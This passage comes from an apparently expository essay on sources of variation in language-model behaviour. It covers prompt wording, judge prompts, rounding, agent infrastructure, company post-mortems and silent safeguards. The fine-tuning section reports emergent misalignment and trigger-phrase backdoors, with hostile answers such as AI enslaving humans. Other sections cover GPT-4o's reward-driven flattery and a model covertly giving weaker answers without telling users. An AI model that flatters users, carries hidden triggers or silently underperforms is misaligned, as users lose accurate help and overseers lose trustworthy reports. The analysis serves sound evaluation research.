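For 2026 models, a sensible rewrite of a clear question usually moves the average by a few points or less. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose between saving people, animals and objects, reached a similar conclusion after testing rewrites of 262 of its prompts. Effects are still larger when the text is damaged, when the model must decide whether to act, and when there is no single right answer. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gives an example of the last case. Some models chose very different genes in response to two similarly worded requests for the 20 most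 important genes in a borderline list, although each request produced almost the same selection every time. Checking only whether each prompt gave repeatable results would have missed this difference.

### When the prompt belongs to the judge

Hua and colleagues got steady scores by using a language model as the judge. Judging was easy because the model could compare each answer with the correct one. Often no correct answer is available, and then the judge's instructions become another setting.

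Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label each reply as harmful or not. Zhang wrote 12 versions of Claude's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and tested each version on the same replies. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies labelled harmful was 13.3 percent under one version and 37.5 percent under another. For GPT-4.1, the lowest and highest shares were only 2.1 percentage points apart.

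Most of the movement came from changes to surface wording, such as replacing "senior AI safety evaluator" with "seasoned content safety specialist", and less came from changes to the judge's method. It was concentrated in copyright requests, where people might also disagree about whether a close paraphrase does harm. The models at the two ends of the ranking kept their places, but in the middle, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the judge's prompt in 84 percent of resampled test sets. Zhang had no human labels and so couldn't determine which version of the prompt is right. A published harm rate still means little without the judge's exact instructions, and a company that edits them between two releases may report progress that comes only from the edit.

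Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the wording stays the same. To separate this inconsistency from the effect of rewording, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges each item under two wordings, and each wording twice. If a judge repeats 95 percent of its verdicts when nothing changes and 85 percent when the wording changes, rewording lowers its consistency by 10 percentage points. They found that rewording lowered consistency on all four of their tasks, most of all when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five.

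The authors had withdrawn an earlier version of this benchmark. One of its templates reversed the meaning of yes and no, so consistent judges were counted as inconsistent. When an evaluator finds a surprising effect of wording, it is worth checking first that the two wordings are equivalent.

### One sentence, and where it stands

Operators often add a sentence to a system prompt or remove one. *MemToC* (2026), which tests what models do when a tool's answer conflicts with their own, measured the effect of removing a single sentence. The sentence stated that the tool could not be called again and gave no hint about whether the tool was reliable. Without it, the model followed a correct tool 9.3 points less often (confidence interval 4.8 to 13.8 points, 378 cases).

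The paper also reports that removing the sentence did not affect the model's resistance to wrong tools. Measured resistance fell by 1.9 points, but with only 162 cases the interval runs from a fall of 6.8 to a rise of 3.1, so a fall nearly as large as the first effect is still possible.

The position of a sentence may matter as well as its content. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians or socialists. They put this information either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and asked for a 200-word description of each of the 50 groups. A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative scores across audiences, then averaged these gaps.

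The gaps were larger with the system prompt than with the user's message for five of the six models. The increase was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the average rose by 0.335 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o mini showed no real difference. When the system prompt said that the user was a socialist, Claude wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo", but when the user's message said so, Claude described them neutrally as moderates who draw on both sides.

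In a second task, the models ranked four cases by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt described the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message gave that description. Five of the six pairs agree, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. For most models, rankings differed more from those given with no description when the description was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

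However, the experiment changed the instructions as well as the position of the user's description. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message did not. An instruction to stay true to a socialist identity could easily produce an unkind description of centrists in either place. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers would have to test four versions, with the user's description in each place, both with and without that instruction. The study is good evidence that one hidden sentence about the user can change a model's tone and priorities, but it only weakly supports the claim that position causes the change.

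### How rounding changes an answer

A model can give different answers to the same prompt on different machines, even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) traced this to rounding.

Most operators run language models in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant digits. That is about as precise as the three-digit machine that gave 100 or 101 for the same sum, depending on the order of addition.

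A model performs billions of such additions for every token, and small discrepancies reach the final scores. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one set-up. On another, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know". After that word, the two answers can differ in their reasoning and reach different results.

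The researchers ran four small open models on 12 set-ups that combined two types of processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. Batch size is the number of requests a machine handles at once. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering.

| Number format | 30 competition problems (AIME 2024) | 500 problems (MATH500) |
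|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 9.15 points | 1.04 points |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer steps) | 5.74 points | 1.12 points |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0 | 0.12 points |

The standard deviation of nine points looks large mainly because the test is small. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so nine points is fewer than three problems. On the 500-problem test, more than 90 percent of the BF16 answers differed somewhere in their text, but accuracy barely changed. Rounding mostly replaces one answer with another of similar quality.

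Silent changes are hard to detect by comparing texts, because a different answer to the same question may mean only that the server was busier. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the batch size changes how a processor splits up its long sums, so other people's traffic can alter a user's answer. The company wrote replacement routines that always add in the same order. These make matrix multiplication about 20 percent slower, and the results can still differ between types of processor.

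Running everything in FP32 nearly removes the problem but, according to Yuan and colleagues, doubles memory use and running time. They also tested a less demanding mix that stores the parameters in 16 bits and calculates in 32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged. They did not test very large models, so the size of the effect in big commercial services is unknown.

### Memory limits and loose ends in coding tests

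Coding agents, which write programs, run them and correct them over many steps, depend even more on the machine they run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and tried six limits on these resources, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit.

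The success rate was 6 points higher with no memory limit than with the strictest one. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks, but scores stayed within the noise because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, scores rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6, because agents used the extra memory for steps that a tighter limit would have stopped, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory, so the limit affects which model looks better.

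On SWE-bench, where agents fix real software bugs, increasing memory fivefold raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on such tests unless the set-ups are documented and match.

Repeating a run with nothing changed already produces differences of that size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of the test. A score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Small changes are hard to detect with 500 problems. By the paired formula, if two versions disagree on 10 percent of the problems, a single run of each can reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more, and agents that vary from run to run disagree more often than that.

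Sometimes the evaluator can't run the full set. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70 percent of those 477 would score between 66.8 and 71.4 percent on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

Limiting what the agents could look up had a larger effect. Cursor, the company behind the code editor, used an AI agent to review successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on the related test SWE-bench Pro. It concluded that the model had found and copied the existing fix in 63 percent of them. Cursor then hid the project's change history and restricted internet access. Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Because Cursor made both changes together, the result doesn't show how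 much each contributed. But both removed a way to find the existing fix, and Opus's 14-point drop is far larger than the variation between runs.

### Training on a narrow task

Unlike the changes described so far, fine-tuning alters the model's parameters. A modest amount of fine-tuning can affect behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. They then asked the model about other topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned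 model's rate was about 6 percent.

Two controls did not produce this effect. One fine-tuned the model on secure code, and the other used the same insecure code but with the user asking for it, say for a class on computer security. The assistant's side of the training data was the same in both insecure-code versions, so the difference came from the user's request. The amount of data also mattered, since 500 examples had much less effect than 6,000.

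An evaluator needs only a few dozen answers to detect a rise from 0 to 20 percent. Knowing what to ask is harder, because a team that has fine-tuned a model for coding will naturally test its coding. In another version of the experiment, the researchers put insecure code only in examples that contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent, so an evaluator who asked the right questions without the phrase would have missed the problem.

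Other groups have reproduced the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. They got harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40 percent of the time, and saw the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI also found it in their own models, and reversed it with a few hundred examples of good behaviour. The rates vary widely with the model, the data and the questions, so the 20 percent figure can't be taken as typical of fine-tuning.

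Fine-tuning on data that looks meaningless can pass a trait from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to make GPT-4.1 nano love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Lists from a model without the owl prompt had no such effect. When the lists came from a model fine-tuned on insecure code, the copy gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of the test questions, compared with less than 1 percent for the controls.

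The transfer generally failed when the two models had different origins. This fits a mathematical result in the same paper. If two models start from the same parameters, training one a small step towards the other's outputs also moves its parameters towards the other's, whatever the outputs are about. A reader who inspects the numbers finds nothing wrong because the transfer doesn't depend on what they mean.

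Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a small number of points in the text where models with different preferences would have produced different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the transfer, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. A developer who trains a new model on output from an older, related model still has to test the finished model for inherited traits, because reading the data may not reveal them.

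## Company reports on accidental changes

Developers test models before release, but some changes with unintended effects still reach the public. The company may then publish a post-mortem, an engineers' account of what went wrong. One post-mortem by OpenAI and two by Anthropic together cover seven changes in enough detail to follow each from the edit to the fix. They also contain some evidence on whether regular users notice when a product they know gets worse, a question that the experiments on people left open.

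### A reward for pleasing users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's responses with several reward signals and decides how much each one counts. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

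An invented example shows how little re-weighting this can take. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

Training favours the frank answer as long as w is below one third, so raising w from 30 to 36 percent switches it to the flattering one. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, so we don't know how close they were to such a threshold.

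The update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, so the thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so the signal is only a likely contributor.

The combined model did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The A/B test was a poor substitute for such a measure because its data included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If those clicks reward flattery in training, they also raise a flattering model's score in the test. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the same weakness when they approved more of the trained model's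 wrong answers.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were worried about tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI relied on its metrics and launched the new version. It made no announcement because it expected users to find the change subtle. After two days of user feedback and internal monitoring, it realised the change was not subtle, and late on Sunday, April 27, it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

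The testers correctly sensed a problem that didn't show up in the metrics, but it's hard to say how much weight such impressions deserve in general, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel that a model is off when nothing is wrong with it. The company has since said that it will let such concerns block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

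Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor: Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own software, but Claude's answers are supposed to be equally good on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how Claude fell short of this in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on August 5, when a routing error sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, conversations of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31.

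About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A low error rate per request can affect that many people. If each request had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted. But the requests weren't independent. Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too, so some people had a bad session while others saw nothing unusual.

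Ordinary testing was unlikely to catch this early. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a success rate of 70 percent would at first have dropped only to 69.4 percent, a change far too small for a test of a few hundred questions to detect. Once 16 percent of requests were misrouted, the rate would have fallen to 58.8 percent on the same assumption. That drop is easy to see, but only for someone testing the live service that day. Anthropic tested its production systems regularly but not continuously.

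The second fault was easier to recognise. On August 25 Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. As a result, the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might see an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

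### The compiler bug

The third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, when the model should always choose it. Engineers later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. Claude's probabilities are in the coarse BF16 format, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in the finer FP32, so the compiler may convert some operations to FP32 for speed. The flag xla_allow_excess_precision, which is on by default, permits this.

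As a result, two steps that should have identified the same most likely token used different numbers. In a simplified example, a probability of 0.4982 in FP32 becomes 0.4980 in BF16. If one step finds that the highest probability is 0.4982, and the next keeps only tokens that reach this value in the BF16 list, it drops the most likely token, which has only 0.4980 there. Anthropic added a workaround for the temperature-zero case.

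In late August 2025 (the post-mortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), the company deployed a proper fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had been hiding a different bug, in an operation called approximate top-k.

Claude samples only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 99 or 99.9 percent. To find them, the software has to rank the candidates, and a full ranking is slow because the model is spread over many chips. Approximate top-k finds the k most likely tokens faster but makes some mistakes near the bottom of the list, where losing a token with a probability of 0.1 percent hardly matters. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

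Suppose a model gives "normal" a 70 percent probability of being the next word about a blood test, "raised" 25 percent and all other words 5 percent. If "normal" disappears from the list of candidates, the software rescales the remaining 30 percent to 100 percent, and "raised" comes up 25/30 of the time, or 83 percent. The patient will then usually read the wrong answer, even though the model's parameters still give the highest probability to the right one.

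The bug also depended on which operations ran just before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so trying to observe it could make it disappear. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It then switched to exact top-k, which now required much less computation than engineers remembered. Exact top-k can include slightly different tokens near the cutoff, so Anthropic warns that a few developers may want to re-tune their sampling settings.

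### Shorter thinking and shorter answers in Claude Code

The third post-mortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026. This time, all three changes were in the software around the model. The servers and the model's parameters were fine, and developers who used the API noticed no difference.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and the company explained this tradeoff to users in a message inside the product.

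Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort level to medium and announced the change, but it misjudged which effort level users would prefer. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium, which suggests that an announcement does little for users who never change the setting. On April 7, Anthropic restored the higher default.

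The second change introduced a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for its previous edits are available on each new turn. To avoid reprocessing a long conversation every turn, Anthropic caches a processed copy and deletes it after a period of inactivity. The first message in a session resumed after an hour is therefore slow and expensive. On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce this delay and expense by deleting old reasoning once, when such a session resumed.

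The code also deleted older reasoning on every later turn, so Claude could see only its most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude lost even the reasoning behind that task. It kept working, but became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. Each deletion also changed the conversation so that it no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic thinks this mismatch led to seemingly unrelated complaints from other users that their usage allowance was running out too fast.

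The code passed human review, automated review and several layers of software tests. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which is rare in testing. An unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displayed its thinking happened to suppress it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find it. Afterwards, the company had two of its own models review the faulty code. When given access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

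The last change was a line in the system prompt, which Anthropic added on April 16 because the new Opus 4.7 was wordy. It told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no loss in performance. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 performed 3 percent worse with the line in place, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

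The 3 percent drop is weaker evidence than the rest of the post-mortem. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or say whether it means percentage points. The figure also comes from one of several evaluations, and with several, chance alone will sometimes produce a drop in one. Anthropic itself advises scepticism about leads of under 3 points on coding tests. However, two models fell by the same amount, which makes chance less likely, and a limit on text between steps could plausibly hurt a model that works things out as it writes. The line was easy to remove, so Anthropic didn't need proof that it did harm. But the company hasn't published enough to support citing the case as a measurement of what 25 words can do.

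### The seven changes compared

| Change | Intended purpose | Share affected | Days until fixed | Who noticed first | Why tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Better use of feedback and memory, fresher data | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, for everyone after the rollout | 4 until the rollback began | Some expert testers, before launch | No test for sycophancy; the A/B test rewarded approval |
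| Misrouted requests, August 2025 | None (routing error) | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | 30 | Users | Effect small at first; no continuous tests of the live service |
| Corrupted tokens, August 2025 | Faster processing | Not published | 8 | Not stated | No check for out-of-place characters |
| New sampling code, August 2025 | More accurate choice of tokens | Not published | 9–10 (Haiku 3.5), 17–18 (Opus 3) | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, apparently users for Opus 3 | Bug came and went with batch size and neighbouring operations |
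| Medium effort by default, March 2026 | Less waiting | Most Claude Code users, who kept the default | 34 | Users | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Cheaper, faster return to idle sessions | Sessions idle for over an hour; number not published | 15 | Users | Rare condition; two other changes hid the bug |
| 25-word limit, April 2026 | Less wordy replies | Claude Code with three models | 4 | Anthropic, while investigating users' complaints | Too narrow a set of evaluations |

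The size of a change doesn't determine how quickly a company fixes it. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's parameters, within a week because everyone got it at once and its effect was easy to notice. The routing error lasted a month, though it affected only a small share of requests.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests of its live systems. In 2026 its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. The new tests may still have helped, since Anthropic says it could immediately rule out the API and the servers as the cause. The 2026 faults were in the harness, and many employees were using a different build of it from the public one. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have.

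### What a complaint is worth

In five of these seven cases, users complained before the company found the problem, or their complaints prompted the investigation that found it. Users did better here than the laboratory experiments would suggest, but the tasks differ. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had to judge individual answers on subjects they didn't know. A programmer who uses Claude Code all day compares this week's sessions with last week's on familiar work, as do many thousands of others.

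InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had begun to do less research before editing files and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both changes are consistent with lower effort and deleted reasoning, although the post-mortem doesn't confirm everything in her report. Saved records are much stronger evidence than impressions from memory, but there was no comparison group, so a change in the kind of work could explain part of the shift.

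These cases may overstate how well users detect changes, because post-mortems exist mainly where a company looked for a fault and found one. Users complain after many launches. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, they called it a step backwards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that the router had been out of action for part of the day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber", Samaa TV reported. The complaints about Claude Fable 5.1 a year later are harder to interpret. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected them from the forum Hacker News on September 1 and 2. The model had come out on September 1, so users could only be comparing it with its predecessor, and their posts are not evidence of a change after release. Other users defended the model, and it later tied for first place in Epoch AI's October grading.

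GPT-6 Astra had the same reception within days of its release that month. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that praise turned into complaints that the model had become stupid, and that many Chinese-speaking users believed OpenAI was routing them to a weaker one. No cause has been confirmed. The article suggests a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits, but gives no evidence for either. On September 15 OpenAI released a new version of the app, and some users said it helped. The update may have repaired something, or users may have seen an improvement because they expected one.

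A wave of complaints is weak evidence of a fault when complaints surge after so many launches. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 launches in 100 have a real fault, and that complaints surge after 90 percent of the faulty launches and 60 percent of the sound ones. Then 18 surges follow faulty launches and 48 follow sound ones, so a launch followed by a surge has a 27 percent chance of being faulty. Reports of a specific symptom, such as foreign words in the middle of an English answer, can be stronger evidence. If they follow 30 percent of faulty launches and 1 percent of sound ones, they follow an average of 6 faulty launches and 0.8 sound ones, so a launch followed by such reports has an 88 percent chance of being faulty.

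In October 2025, OpenAI spent a week investigating complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had been getting worse since a new model arrived in September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reported no single large cause. The general complaint remained unexplained, but the team found a bug in how the model chose tokens and later confirmed that it had caused a more specific problem users had reported, answers that switched languages mid-sentence. The bug affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions.

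The team also found real causes outside the model. When a conversation gets too long, Codex summarises it and starts again from the summary. Results get worse with each summary, and a growing share of sessions relied on them. Users had also connected more outside tools, although simpler set-ups did better in the team's tests. Users who reported a decline may have been right that their results had got worse but mistaken about the cause.

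An investigation that finds no large cause can still miss one. On October 1, 2025, a release of Codex began deleting certain settings that tell programs where to find their supporting code. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, the developer who traced the problem, reports a matrix calculation that took 2.71 seconds with the settings missing and 0.24 with them restored. Codex gave no warning, and the bug affected only users with particular set-ups. OpenAI's inquiry at the end of October didn't find it. The fix came on January 9, 2026, the day after johnzfitch reported the bug with a reproducible test. The bug explains some complaints that Codex felt slow, but not those from September, before the release, or complaints of wrong answers on tasks that never used the missing code.

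In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) directly tested the belief that models get worse after launch and found no detectable decline in Claude Opus 5.5. The model answered the same 78 questions every day, starting two and a half days after its release. Its accuracy was 58.4 percent in the first ten days, 59.2 percent in the next ten and 57.1 percent in the last ten. NinjaHawk had chosen questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The standard error of each change was 1.8 points, so the test could reliably detect only shifts of about 5 points or more on these questions. It also used a fixed version of Claude Code with fixed settings, so it would have missed another 25-word limit if Anthropic had shipped one in a newer version.

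Anthropic probably has the data for a better test of users' judgement. It knows that about 30 percent of Claude Code users had a message misrouted in August 2025, and it could compare how often they and other users complained, though the post-mortem doesn't include this comparison. Because neither group knew which it was in, the comparison would come close to the missing experiment in which researchers secretly change the model for some regular users. However, heavy users were more likely to have a message misrouted and may also complain more.

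### Which incidents become public

Companies decide which incidents to explain. When users complained about GPT-5.5 in May 2026, OpenAI moved the incident from "investigating" to "resolved" in a day and a half without naming a cause, according to the status log copied in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). Editor J's newsletter-style account, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, reports that the head of Codex posted that his team had found and fixed two issues that could explain the decline, and that OpenAI published no post-mortem. Those two issues might have been as instructive as Anthropic's three. When OpenAI opened *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on its status page that October, it listed the affected services and mentioned only "a potential issue".

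The published cases are a poor sample of accidental changes because they tend to be faults that many people noticed, that engineers could explain and that the company was willing to discuss. Faults that make answers slightly worse for a few users, or worse in a way users like, are the least likely to be published. GPT-4o's flattery was of the second kind, and it came to light because it was excessive.

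Readers also have to trust the companies' account of their motives. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save itself money, and that faster responses were an excuse. The post-mortem mentions both speed and the cost to users, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered most. Anthropic also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with the effort change only if "model" means the parameters, because the company made medium effort the default after testing it and finding it slightly less capable.

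## Deliberate changes that users were not told about

Anthropic released a model that it had set up to give weaker answers to some requests without telling the user, within two months of writing that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is the best-documented case of a deliberate silent change, because the company described it in the model's system card. There is less documentation for xAI, OpenAI and Meta.

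### Claude Fable 5's invisible limits

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its launch post listed three subjects that would trigger a classifier: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on the output of another). The older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer those requests, and the user would see a notice. Page 13 of the 319-page system card described a fourth subject, "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), software that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. For these requests, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective without notifying the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), which reproduces the original passage, points out that the launch post left this subject out.

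The card named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by inserting an instruction the user can't see. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour in a chosen way. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In a common version, about 65,000 trained numbers produce a correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of nearly 17 million parameters.

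A company can switch any of these on for one request and off for the next, and an auditor who inspected only the original parameters would not detect them.

According to the original card, Fable 5 itself would answer, at reduced strength. Some news accounts, including *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), instead reported that the program would default to a less capable model. Weakening a model in just one area is difficult. According to Anthropic's revised card, early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures, which the company associated with apparent distress in the model. It found no increase in such distress with the version it launched.

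The widely repeated figure of 0.03 percent comes from the first version of the system card, where Anthropic estimated the share of traffic that the limits would affect. Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the sentence containing the 0.03 percent figure. Anthropic removed that figure when it revised the passage on June 11.

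The average is therefore a poor guide to what those organisations would experience. If they sent 0.1 percent of all traffic, about 30 percent of their requests would get a weakened answer. If they sent ten times as many requests as the average customer, the share would be 3 percent. An outsider sending typical requests would have to send more than 3,000 on average to get one weakened answer, and would still have to recognise it.

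### Why Anthropic hid the limits

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work at all. It feared speeding up rivals whose models might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards, although it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms of service also banned using Claude to build competing models, and a technical limit would affect the companies most willing to break that ban. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards also protect the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

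These reasons would justify an open refusal just as well. Anthropic explained the secrecy only afterwards, in an announcement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. An invisible one could be ready sooner and target a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives.

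Probing works because a visible refusal gives an attacker feedback after every attempt. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* mentions a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on whether the classifier flagged the last version. A silent limit removes most of this feedback.

Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 70 percent of some kind of task but 50 percent under the limit, and an attacker wants to know which of two wordings avoids the limit. If refusals are visible, one attempt with each wording may be enough. Otherwise, the attacker needs about 90 graded attempts with each, according to the formula for comparing two success rates (7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.2²).

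The security argument is sound but incomplete. Anthropic gave no false-positive rates for the two designs, so we can't tell how much precision the secrecy added. Another question in the post is why, if silent limits are harder to defeat, the company didn't use them against cyberattacks, which seem more urgent. One possible answer is that a weakened answer about an attack may still be dangerous, whereas a worse training pipeline mainly slows a rival down.

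Readers of the post disagreed about who the limits would stop. One argued that China would spend a few hours learning the pattern and then treat a weak answer as a refusal, so the limits would fool only ordinary people. Another doubted that someone who had never seen the model at full strength could do this easily. A few hours seems too short, given how many graded attempts each comparison can take, but a large laboratory can afford thousands of attempts, unlike most doctoral students.

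### What the critics objected to

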